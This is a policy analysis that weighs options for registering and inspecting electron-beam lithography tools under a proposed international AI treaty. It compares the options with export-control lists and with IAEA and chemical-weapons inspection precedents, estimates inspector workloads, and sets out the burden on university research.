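| | Mask making, 3B001.f.3 | Direct writing, 3B001.f.4 | Britain 1994, both uses |
|---|---|---|---|
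| Type of beam | Electron, ion or laser | Electron | Electron, ion or laser |
| Spot or beam size | Under 65 nm, with placement error under 17 nm | 15 nm or less | Under 200 nm |
| Overlay error | Under 23 nm on the mask | Under 27 nm | Better than ±200 nm |
| Feature size | No test | No test | Under 1,000 nm |

A machine needs to pass only one of the size or error tests in its column. Placement error is how far a feature lands from its intended position on the plate, and overlay error is how far one layer lands from its proper position over another.

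The EU updated its list again on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) relays the Commission's summary of the changes, which mentions EUV lithography, EUV masks and deposition equipment but no change for electron-beam tools.

The mask-making limits would suit a registry fairly well. After the scanner's fourfold reduction, a placement error of 17 nanometres on the plate becomes about 4 nanometres on the wafer. That is a large error for a 7-nanometre process, whose finest wires are about 20 nanometres wide, so a writer that fails these tests would have difficulty making the critical masks. Older machines can pass, however. JEOL USA's *JBX-3050MV Electron Beam Lithography System* lists a shaped-beam writer for the 45- to 32-nanometre generations with a position accuracy of 10 nanometres. That is well inside the limit, so the machine would qualify if its beam is fine enough.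 At the other end of the range, *Recent advancements of multibeam mask writer MBM-3000* (Oshiro, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) describes a NuFlare machine with beams only 12 nanometres wide.

The direct-writing limits are a poor match because they cover how finely and accurately a tool draws, but not its speed. Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports lines of 8 nanometres or less and an overlay accuracy of 12 nanometres for its research machine, which would meet both limits. Multibeam's production machine, the MBX, draws coarser features and might meet only the overlay limit. The university also offers its machine for making photomasks, so the division between mask making and direct writing depends partly on what the maker designed a machine to do.

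The MATCH Act would cover everything under 3B001, so its "key chokepoint" equipment would include advanced mask writers and many university spot-beam tools.

### From export rules to a registry

Treaty drafters could still save time by borrowing the export-control entries. Makers already classify their models under them, and customs and licensing offices have records of past shipments. Westcon-Comstor's copy of the American list also covers masks for controlled chips and the molybdenum–silicon blanks for EUV masks, so a treaty body that wanted to account for masks or blanks would not need to write new definitions from scratch.

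Export rules apply only when a machine crosses a border. A Japanese university needs no export licence to buy a tool from JEOL, a Japanese company, and a Chinese laboratory needs none to buy a Chinese-made Xizhi. A microscope can also be sold as an exempt instrument and later converted into a lithography tool. The treaty would need its own requirement to declare existing machines, domestic sales, conversions and scrapping.

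A registry would also need a different approach to thresholds. The 1994 British rules controlled a tool with a 100-nanometre spot and a 100-nanometre overlay error. The same tool would meet none of the size and error criteria in 3B001.f.3 and f.4. Loosening controls on old technology makes sense for exporters, since rivals can eventually buy the same thing elsewhere, but a registry that did this would lose track of machines that still work.

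For direct writing, the missing measure is speed at a given line width. A multi-beam mask writer that takes ten hours to write a standard advanced mask covers about 13.5 square centimetres an hour. The spot-beam tool in the wafer example covers about 0.07 at 1 nanoampere, nearly 200 times less. At 100 nanoamperes the same tool covers about 7, more than half the mask writer's rate, but it can no longer draw the finest lines. A threshold based only on area per hour could therefore put hundreds of university machines in the same class as a mask writer. A threshold that also specified line width would separate them, and an inspector could check whether a tool meets it by timing a test pattern.

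## What inspection would take, and how treaties scale it

An inspector has to stand next to the tool to time a test pattern, which is far more demanding for the owner than filling in a form. Registration can create three separate burdens. A declaration gives the treaty body a description of the tool, its owner and its location. A presence visit confirms that the tool is there. In an output check, inspectors examine what the tool has been writing, and they have to repeat the check for as long as the tool works.

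A declaration might take an owner an hour, and another hour whenever the tool moves, changes hands or is scrapped. Chemical companies already do more. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces, requires members to declare relevant chemicals and facilities every year, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that British declarations draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies.

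According to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, a national system compiles each country's nuclear holdings before the state reports them to the IAEA. Under the same arrangement, a university would report its electron-beam tool to its own government and might never deal with the treaty body. The list would be easy to run. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts about 55,600 active items in the agency's registry of its own equipment, roughly nine times the highest estimate for electron-beam tools worldwide.

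Most of the work in a presence visit is travel. On site, the inspector reads the serial numbers, compares them with the declaration and the maker's delivery record, and checks that the machine is complete. Output checks are much harder and are probably worthwhile only for mask writers and production machines.

### What an inspector could check at a mask writer

The inspector would start by checking the machine's identity. The registry should not identify a writer by a part that wears out, such as the blanking chip, which is replaced every few years in an IMS machine. The vacuum chamber and stage are better identifiers.

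Seals work best on machines that nobody is using. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that nuclear inspectors use seals to tell whether anyone has used equipment between visits. A treaty body could seal a retired mask writer the same way and then check only the seal. On a working writer, the treaty body can instead seal a box containing its own instruments, such as an hours meter, a recorder for the job log and a camera on the hatch where plates enter. Plates travel in closed carriers, so the camera would count them without seeing any patterns.

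Inspectors could use the hours meter to check whether the job log is complete. If a multi-beam writer takes ten hours per mask and has run for 1,500 hours since the last visit, it should have written about 150 masks. If the log lists only 125, the missing 25 would be enough for the critical layers of a 7-nanometre DUV chip, at the low end of the estimate. The owner may have a good explanation, because calibration and test patterns also use beam time, and some writers have slower modes. The log would therefore need to include test jobs and the mode used for each job. For a shaped-beam writer, inspectors would have to calculate the expected time from the number of shots in each job.

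The other check is to balance blank plates against finished masks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the physical inventory listing used for the nuclear material balance. A facility counts and measures all its nuclear material, then reports the type, amount, form and location, and any changes since the last report. A mask shop could list its plates as blank, written, rejected or shipped. Plates are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted individually and given serial numbers.

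The plate count and the beam-time meter cover different ways of cheating. A shop that leaves a job out of the log still uses up a plate. If it smuggles in a blank plate to keep the count correct, the job still uses beam time. To beat both checks, the shop would also have to falsify the meter reading, so the treaty body would have to own the meter and protect it from tampering.

A full visit might take two inspectors two or three days. Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, from the Spanish nuclear industry association, says inspectors check monitoring systems and seals, take samples and then go through the results with the site's staff, which can take a day or more. A mask shop has no radioactive traces to sample, so its inspectors would depend more on the records.

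### Protecting designs and secrets

Owners would worry about what else the inspectors see. A merchant mask shop holds the layouts of many customers, some of whom compete. A national laboratory may use its writer for classified devices. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this problem the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that the openness that proves a state is complying may also make it less secure. In the MIRI draft, the technical body would initially answer to the United States and China, so each would have reason to fear that inspectors were collecting secrets for the other.

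The usual reply is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives examples for challenge inspections, which one member can demand when it suspects another of cheating. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover displays, log off computers and have inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than a basic safeguards agreement, also allows limits that protect commercial secrets. The protocol was in force in 144 states in June 2025, according to the IAEA.

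Managed access suits the physical checks at a mask shop. Staff could switch off the screens, close the plate carriers and take inspectors directly to the writer. The inspectors could still read the serial numbers, check the meter and count plates, but they would not learn whether the 150 masks in the log were for car chips or AI processors.

Hashed job records could help with that. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing one shape gives a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the layout. A system for masks could work as follows:

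1. The shop calculates a hash for each layout file before writing the mask, and records it with the plate number and time.
2. A sealed recorder sends the record to the treaty body.
3. The chip plant that receives the mask reports the plate number and the hash that its own copy of the file gives.
4. The treaty body matches the two reports and asks about any mask that has no declared destination.

This would reveal a missing mask without showing anyone the design, but it would not catch a false description. If a shop and a declared plant both described an AI processor as a car chip, their hashes would still match. Inspectors at the plant would have to catch that by examining the finished chips.

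The hash is also weak evidence if it comes from a computer the owner controls, because the owner could hash one file and draw another. Checking the data as it enters the writer would be safer, but the multi-beam model of 2016 already took in 120 gigabits per second, so the recorder would need fast hardware of its own. Testing finished masks would be cheaper. The inspector picks a mask and a few small areas on it at random. The shop's inspection machine, which someone would still need to verify, compares those areas with the hashed file and reports only whether they match.

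Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties verify together and that can run computations on private data without revealing it. Such a centre could in principle examine a mask layout and report only whether it belongs to a restricted AI chip. They designed it to check AI computations and expect it to need serious investment. Mask shops would also have to trust it with their customers' files, and many would be reluctant to.

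Even the records that remain visible could reveal confidential business information, since a rise in one customer's mask orders may show when its next chip is coming. The treaty body could replace customers' names with codes and delay some reports, but delays also give a cheating state more time.

Classified laboratories are harder to inspect because a tool's existence may itself be secret. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, and a state could apply the same rule by moving a mask writer to an unclassified building. If it refuses, inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion. According to a joint statement to the IAEA's board, published by the UK government (2026) in June, Iran was still preventing verification everywhere except the Bushehr power plant. As a result, the agency could reach no conclusion for 2025 about material that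 included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Nuclear inspections have never fully solved this problem for the most powerful states. In 2023 the IAEA drew conclusions about all nuclear material in 74 states, but for the five recognised nuclear powers its conclusion covered only selected facilities. An AI treaty that opened classified American and Chinese laboratories would require more access from those governments than the nuclear system does.

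### How the chemical treaty sets its tiers

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a similar mix of dangerous specialised sites and ordinary industry. It puts chemicals into three schedules according to their risk and their civilian uses, and has a separate category for plants making other organic chemicals. The convention's verification annex sets the yearly thresholds for a plant.

| Category | Typical chemicals | Declaration required | Routine inspection possible |
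|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin | Production above small laboratory amounts | At all declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with limited civilian use | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

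For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so many plants have to report without being open to routine inspection. Inspectors can normally stay for up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site but only 24 at a Schedule 3 site. A registry for electron-beam tools could likewise ask for a form from owners whom inspectors would rarely or never visit.

A government can also collect more than the convention requires. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) says Britain applies no minimum threshold when it reports national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

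The OPCW makes only a few hundred industry inspections a year. Its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The usual number before the pandemic was 241, and India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urged the organisation to return to it. Historically, most industry inspections have been at plants in the lowest-risk category, which is by far the largest. The 2026 budget is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification, including work on chemical weapons themselves.

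That money doesn't always arrive. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. An inspection plan for electron-beam tools should therefore still work if a major government stops paying.

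### Small holders in the nuclear system

The IAEA has two precedents for research tools. One is the "location outside facilities", a place such as a university, hospital or factory that uses a small amount of nuclear material but isn't a nuclear facility. It still has to account for its material. The other is the small quantities protocol, which reduces the obligations of states with little or no nuclear material.

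The original version of that protocol suspended both the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify. The IAEA revised the standard text in 2005, and by June 2025 the new version applied in 86 states and the original in 13. The agency says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for the states with the original text. If drafters of an AI treaty spare universities from inspections and also waive the initial declaration, the treaty body will have nothing to compare with later evidence.

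For larger nuclear programmes, the agency bases its inspection effort on how a state could get material for a bomb. Staff identify the possible paths and estimate how long each would take. A path is near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if two to five, and long term if five or more. Shorter paths and more sensitive materials get more frequent and intensive checks. For consistency, experts from member states helped define a model hidden facility with standard processing times.

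An AI treaty body could make similar estimates for hidden chip production. A state that already has DUV scanners and a trained workforce might lack only a mask source, so an undeclared mask writer would put it on a short path to making chips. The path would be very long for a state that has only spot-beam tools. Better targeting need not mean more inspections, since most states had the same number or fewer when the IAEA introduced its revised method.

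Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the IAEA's totals for 2025 as nearly 3,000 in-field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The IAEA gives more detail for 2023, when 3,136 verifications at 1,367 facilities and locations outside facilities took 14,302 days, an average of about two visits per site and 4.6 days per visit. These are calendar days, according to the head of safeguards, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, so a short visit may count as a whole day.

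The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, who each spend an estimated 52 days a year in the field on average. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the operational regular budget. The regular safeguards budget for 2023 was €162 million, which comes to about €11,300 per day in the field, though much of that pays for laboratories, cameras and analysts at headquarters.

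### Inspector-days for each answer

The yearly workload for an electron-beam registry is

inspector-days = sites × visits per year × inspectors per visit × days per visit

No public list of sites exists, so the estimate depends on assumptions:

- Mask writers are at 100 sites. Two inspectors visit each site four times a year, for four days including travel and paperwork. That is 32 inspector-days per site.
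- Production machines for direct writing are at 10 sites and get the same treatment.
- About 3,000 spot-beam tools are at 1,500 research and manufacturing sites. A presence visit takes two inspectors two days including travel, or 4 inspector-days.
- If states register all tools, inspectors visit every spot-beam site once a year. If states register by capability, these sites send in a declaration and inspectors visit a random 2% of them, or 30 a year.

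| Answer | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors, at 52 field days each | Cost at the IAEA's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register all | 9,520 | 183 | €108 million |
| Mask writers only | 3,200 | 62 | €36 million |
| By capability | 3,640 | 70 | €41 million |
| None | 0 | 0 | €0 |

Registering every tool would take about two-thirds as many field days as the entire IAEA safeguards system, and registering only mask writers would take less than a quarter as many. The cost estimates are probably too high, because a tool registry would need no nuclear laboratories, although the sealed recorders would be expensive to develop.

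The estimate depends most on how spot-beam sites are assumed to be inspected. A 2% sample would take 120 inspector-days a year, and yearly presence visits to every site would take 6,000. Giving every site the same quarterly output checks as a mask shop would take 48,000, bringing the total for registering all tools to 51,520, more than three and a half times the IAEA's field days in 2023. By comparison, with yearly presence visits, doubling the number of spot-beam sites would raise the total from 9,520 to 15,520.

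A long list is manageable as long as being on it doesn't automatically bring visits. If states listed every tool but visited only 2% of the spot-beam sites, the workload would be 3,640 days, the same as for registration by capability with light declarations.

If inspections cover only mask writers, visit frequency has the largest effect on the inspection workload. Annual visits would take 800 inspector-days a year, and monthly visits would take 9,600. Quarterly visits are a compromise because an advanced chip plant needs roughly three months to process a wafer, so inspectors would often discover missing masks before a hidden plant had finished its first chips. The masks would probably have left the shop by then, since a modern writer can draw 24 to 48 critical masks in 10 to 20 days.

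Permanent inspectors would be faster but far too expensive for most sites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Keeping just two inspectors at each of 100 mask shops would take 73,000 inspector-days a year.

Remote monitoring is a better way to shorten the delay. In the same authors' study of 33 arms control treaties, inspectors from international bodies used it eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to check on each other. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission. If sealed recorders at mask shops sent plate counts and running hours every day, one yearly visit might be enough, with extra visits when the numbers didn't match. Owners might object to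 the constant connection, especially at classified sites.

Hiring could delay the registry even if money does not. The IAEA's introductory course lasts six months, and two recent groups had 11 new inspectors each. At about 22 graduates a year, a body that trained at the same pace would need almost three years to staff a registry of mask writers only, and more than eight to staff yearly visits to every tool. Recruiting service engineers from toolmakers might be faster, but those companies need the same people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year.

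### Five machines under each answer

| Machine | Register all | Mask writers only | By capability | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam writer in a captive mask shop | Output checks | Output checks | Output checks | No routine check |
| Old shaped-beam writer | Output checks, or a seal if idle | Output checks, or a seal if idle | Output checks, or a seal if idle | No routine check |
| Multi-column direct-writing tool at a university | Output checks | Not covered | Output checks | No routine check |
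| Ordinary spot-beam tool | Yearly presence visit | Not covered | Declaration and a small chance of a visit | No routine check |
| Tool in a classified laboratory | Declaration and managed access | Covered only if it is a mask writer | Depends on the type of tool | No routine check |

Output checks would add most at a captive shop, because without invoices or shipping records, the job log and plate count may be the only evidence of what it made. Confidentiality is also simpler there than at a merchant shop, because the designs mostly belong to one company. If the registry leaves out electron-beam tools, inspectors at the neighbouring chip plant could still ask where its masks came from, but they would have no right to see the mask writer's log and could not detect masks sent elsewhere.

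An old shaped-beam writer may be easier to inspect but harder to find. If it is unused in a warehouse, the treaty body can seal it and check the seal once a year. If the owner wants to scrap it, an inspector can watch someone cut up the column and stage. It is difficult to find a machine that a dealer sold before the treaty began if its current owner doesn't declare it. A capability threshold based only on speed could also exempt an old machine that is accurate enough to write masks for a 7-nanometre DUV chip.

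National Tsing Hua University has ordered an MBX, so the university case is no longer hypothetical. Inspectors could not rely on a plate count there, since a university cleanroom uses plain wafers for many purposes. The machine's schedule would be more useful. One dense wafer layer takes about four days, so an attempt to make large chips would occupy a shared machine for months, and other researchers would complain. At today's speeds, yearly visits and a job log would probably be enough.

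The machine will also be in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a treaty that couldn't inspect there would miss much more than one university tool. The IAEA set a workable precedent by adding "Taiwan, China" in a footnote to its list of 191 states with safeguards agreements in force.

A yearly visit to an ordinary spot-beam tool would reveal very little. The inspector could confirm the serial number but would find a log full of small, unrelated experiments. An expert would need much longer than two days to decide whether any of them broke the treaty. Under a light declaration, the registry would record that the tool exists, and inspectors would investigate its use only in the rare cases where other evidence raised suspicion.

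A classified laboratory could refuse even the declaration. If the treaty exempts all classified sites, a state can hide a mask writer by moving it into one, but if it exempts none, some governments may refuse to sign. One compromise is for the state to report the number and type of its classified spot-beam tools without giving exact locations, but to offer managed access to any mask writer. Inspectors could check the hours meter and count plates entering and leaving without seeing the layouts. They might still disagree with the laboratory about what the plates were for.

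### Research tools or chip plants

Visiting every spot-beam site once a year would take 6,000 inspector-days. The same effort would cover 750 visits to chip plants, with two inspectors spending four days on each visit. If 50 plants in the world could make AI chips, each could have 15 extra visits a year. Alternatively, the treaty body could keep 16 inspectors on duty every day, about half the number the Americans had at Votkinsk.

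Inspectors' time would generally be better spent at chip plants. One declared plant can make more AI chips in a day than all the world's spot-beam tools could make in a year. Inspectors at a plant can also see what the masks are for, which a mask shop's records cannot prove. But extra visits eventually add less, and visits to declared plants will not find a hidden one.

Random checks could deal with spot-beam tools at much lower cost. The roughly 600 tools that one training run at the MIRI limit would require are 20% of the assumed 3,000. Suppose a state diverts that many, spread over 20% of the sites, and inspectors visit 30 sites at random. The chance that they miss every diverted site is

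0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

Even if inspectors recognised the diversion just half the time, they would miss it completely in only about 4% of cases. The calculation assumes the state declared the tools and left them in place. If it gathered all 600 in one building, a random visit would probably miss them, but hundreds of laboratories would have lost their machines, and the makers would be servicing the tools at a new address.

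Random checks work much less well for mask writers, because a hidden plant needs only one. If one of 100 shops is cheating, inspectors who visit two a year have a 98% chance of missing it that year. That is the strongest reason to visit every mask shop but only a few research sites.

The treaty body could use the time it saved to monitor public sources. Krawec describes the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour each day sorting the results. A similar system for lithography could compare the registry with university booking pages, research papers that name a tool, and advertisements for service engineers. It could find many undeclared research tools without on-site inspections, though it would be less useful against a military programme that publishes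 nothing.

Inspectors would also need time for unscheduled visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. For electron-beam tools, the trigger could be a missing mask writer, a plate count that doesn't balance, or an order for spare parts from an unregistered address.

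## What registration would cost science

Registration would take up inspectors' time at the treaty body, and it would also burden laboratories. Listing a tool would be the smallest burden, since a university could declare one in about an hour. The burden would be far greater if the treaty also required the university to get permission before moving the tool, name the people who use it or explain what they are making.

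### What researchers make with an electron beam

Research devices often need only a few very fine features, in a layout that changes from one experiment to the next. *Gatemon qubits based on in-situ ternary InAsSb/Al nanowire Josephson junctions* (2026) describes a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, built around a nanowire. The researchers used an electron beam to write the capacitors, readout resonators and control lines in aluminium, again to mark out an insulating layer for the nanowire's control electrode, and a third time for the metal contacts. In *The superconducting grid-states qubit* (2025), the team patterned the large parts with light and used a Raith electron-beam machine only for the Josephson junctions (the thin barriers between superconductors that the qubit depends on) and their connecting leads.

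In photonics, *Sub-microsecond conformational dynamics in an optical nanocavity* (Sung, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes a silicon beam 220 nanometres thick with a slot about 55 nanometres wide. Light concentrates in the slot, and a protein that drifts in changes the colour of light the device reflects. The team watched a single molecule of ferritin, which stores iron in the body, switch between two states 71,718 times in 8.5 seconds. A narrower slot gives a stronger signal but can keep the protein out.

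X-ray researchers also use electron beams to make test patterns, none of which could run an AI model. *Soft X-ray Reflection Ptychography* (2026) describes a way of imaging surfaces. The team wrote a star and some barcodes in gold 32 nanometres thick and checked how well the method reproduced them.

### A laboratory with 265 users

Groups like these often share their tools. Fitzpatrick's *Annual update* describes one shared laboratory, at the University of Waterloo in Canada. It had 265 users in the year to April 2025, working for 101 principal investigators, the senior researchers who hold the accounts. About a quarter of the users came from other universities or from companies. Fees covered 74% of the laboratory's expenses, and the electron-beam writer earned more in fees than any other tool. The laboratory therefore loses income as well as research time on a day when the writer is idle.

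The laboratory's software already records bookings and actual use separately, because people miss appointments. The laboratory could probably give an inspector a job log without new equipment. But a booking system is meant for billing, so its records link machine time to particular people and research groups, and a registry of tools doesn't need that information.

American facilities work the same way on a larger scale. The National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI), a network of 16 shared sites, had 15,263 users in the year to September 2025, of whom 5,163 were new. Users averaged 79 hours each. The outside users came from more than 1,100 institutions, including 616 small companies. Another 139 companies do not appear on the published list because their contracts with the sites keep them anonymous. A treaty that required a list of users would break those contracts unless the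 treaty body kept the names secret.

These figures don't show how many users are foreign students. NNCI counts 44 users from foreign institutions, but it classifies people by where they work or study, so a Chinese or Indian doctoral student at an American university counts as a local user. *Export Controls* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, puts the number of foreign students at American universities in 2018 at over 1.2 million. Most never use a cleanroom, but a rule restricting tools by nationality would affect many more people than the 44.

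### From an hour's paperwork to months of delay

If every owner of the assumed 3,000 spot-beam tools spent an hour a year on declarations, the total would be less than two people's full-time work. Declaring users would be more of a burden. An hour of paperwork for each of Waterloo's 265 users would add up to more than a quarter of the time the laboratory logged for equipment training that year. Users also come and go constantly, so the declarations would need regular updating.

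Inspections would reduce the time machines are available. A yearly presence visit that stopped a machine for a whole day would take up 0.3% of its year. Quarterly output checks of four days each would take up to 4% if the machine stood idle throughout. Most laboratories could manage either, but a visit during a long exposure would ruin the sample.

A long stoppage is much worse. One of Waterloo's plasma etchers had averaged over 1,400 hours of use annually before a fault kept it out of service for nearly the whole year. Fitzpatrick calls this a major hurdle for many projects, because no other university laboratory in southern Ontario had a comparable tool. Sealing an electron-beam writer under a treaty while officials settled a dispute would do the same kind of damage.

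The pandemic gives a rough measure of what happens when researchers lose access. NNCI's facility hours fell by a third in the year to September 2020. Local users later returned in greater numbers than before, but in 2025 use by outside academics was still about 7% below its earlier peak. NNCI suggests that distance made it harder for them to return, and that federal funding cuts may have contributed in the last year. Extra steps to gain access would therefore probably hurt visitors from smaller universities most, since they have no cleanroom of their own.

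Yet the sites reported 3,054 journal papers in 2019, 3,037 in 2020 and 3,094 in 2021. Researchers presumably wrote up experiments they had already done, and NNCI warns that its counts are incomplete. Anyone who judged a registry's effect by paper counts over the next year or two could therefore miss a serious loss of laboratory time.

Delays in buying or moving tools could set research back more than inspections would. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires consent for moving AI chip equipment. If getting that consent for a research tool took six months, the wait would use up an eighth of a four-year doctorate. Laboratories often reorganise. In a single year, Waterloo's took over six pieces of equipment from another group at the university, though none were lithography tools. For transfers of AI chips, the draft requires at least 14 days' notice and approval by the technical body.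 Requiring only notice for research tools would let the registry record where they were going and would rarely delay anyone.

Unpublished work needs protection too. The layout of an experimental device may be most of the invention, and an inspector who opens the pattern file sees it months before it is submitted to a journal. NNCI's sites reported 519 patents, applications and invention disclosures for 2024. A leak before filing could prevent an inventor from getting a patent. A presence visit avoids this risk if staff switch off the screens, but an output check in which inspectors ask what each pattern was for does not.

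### What export controls have done to universities

Universities already follow rules that restrict who may receive certain technical information. American law treats releasing information about a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The Association of American Universities' *Science and Security Resource Document* says the government added these "deemed exports" to its regulations in 1994. It also describes the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts most campus research from the controls if universities ordinarily publish and share the results.

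The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research but not the conduct of the research or the tools, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016). So a student may be free to publish a measurement but still need a licence to learn certain things about the machine that made the sample.

The export rules define "use" of a machine as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it, and instruction generally has to cover all six before it counts as controlled technology. In 2005 the Commerce Department considered changing the "and" in that list to "or", so that teaching a foreign student just to operate a controlled tool could have required a licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) recounts that many academics predicted massive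 disruption and that the department withdrew the idea in May 2006. Their prediction was therefore never tested.

The evidence of harm from the rules that did take effect comes from complaints rather than measurements. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that the Association of University Export Control Officers said many of its members knew of cases where poor understanding of the rules had delayed or prevented research. The association didn't say how many projects were affected or how many months they lost. Its members want clearer guidance from the government, so they have a reason to stress the problems. GAO auditors partly support them, having found that official guidance did not address the issues most relevant to universities.

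Some of the burden came from caution beyond what the law required. The Federation of American Scientists cites a GAO finding that contracting officials were increasingly adding restrictions to research that universities considered fundamental. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that universities complied by concentrating on fundamental research. That is a sensible way to avoid breaking the rules, but any projects they turned down would never be counted as delayed.

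A treaty registry would not have to copy these rules. China would be a founding member of the MIRI agreement, so a ban on Chinese students using American tools would make little sense. Students from countries outside the agreement could still face limits, and the draft's notes list deemed-export rules among the existing laws that could be used to contain restricted research.

### The chemical treaty's 100-gram exemption

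The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with small laboratories more directly. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it allows otherwise banned chemicals for limited purposes such as medicine and research. Even Schedule 1, the most restricted list, includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors use against cancer and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that researchers use to block nerve signals.

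Under the convention's verification annex, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare itself or accept routine inspections. Above that amount, the government must approve and declare the laboratory, inspectors can visit, and production may not exceed 10 kilograms a year. Work on protection against chemical weapons does not qualify for the 100-gram exemption. Making any amount for a weapon remains illegal, and an exempt laboratory can still face a challenge inspection.

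Although a hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people, the exemption relies on a laboratory's output being far smaller than a military stockpile. A state would need 10,000 exempt laboratories to make one tonne in a year. The margin for electron-beam tools is narrower, since about 600 spot-beam machines could in principle supply a training run at the MIRI limit.

A research group uses up its saxitoxin, but a lithography machine may work for 20 years under several owners. An AI treaty could therefore copy the chemical exemption from inspections but still require a one-page declaration, to avoid the IAEA's problem with states that never sent a first report.

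The convention's members also learned that a transfer rule could hurt medicine. The original annex required 30 days' notice before anyone sent a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, including the tiny amounts of saxitoxin that laboratories use to test for shellfish poisoning. The members changed the annex so that medical and diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less need notice only at the time of transfer.

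### The inspection protocol that the United States rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

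On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his country could not support the protocol, even with changes. The United States argued that it would not reliably detect cheating. Vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same fermenters, and a cheating state could clean the equipment before a visit or do the work at an undeclared site. But visits to honest companies could reveal their strains and production methods. The countries with the most legitimate biology would also have had the most to declare, and declarations by biodefence laboratories could show an enemy where a country's defences were weak.

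Defenders replied that the visits were meant to make a cheating state lie in its declarations and keep the story consistent for years, not to prove innocence. The draft gave the host considerable control over what visitors saw, and chemical companies had been receiving OPCW inspectors under similar protections since 1997. Rejecting the protocol left the convention without inspections, and it still has none. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the convention, but they also consider the American concern about proprietary information a real constraint on any AI agreement.

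The American argument is much stronger against inspecting research tools, which are as general-purpose as a fermenter, than against inspecting mask writers, where a missing plate means something specific. The defenders' argument still supports having universities declare their tools, because a state that hides a tool has to keep lying about it.

### How a list of tools could become a list of suspects

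Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research as well as machines. One category of restricted research is "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". The technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor and make available for review, and banned work, which they must prevent. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or provide controlled tools for it.

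It is hard to say how much university work this would cover. *Scaling Two-Dimensional Semiconductor Nanoribbons for High-Performance Electronics* (2026) describes transistors whose channels are strips of single-layer semiconductors, shaped with an electron beam. The work is basic device physics, but it could one day lead to better processors. The current draft restricts only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, so it probably doesn't restrict the nanoribbon work for now. The earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, has no such test for individual projects. Research on faster direct writing is more likely to be restricted under either text, because Scher and colleagues say the ban must cover new ways to make untracked AI chips.

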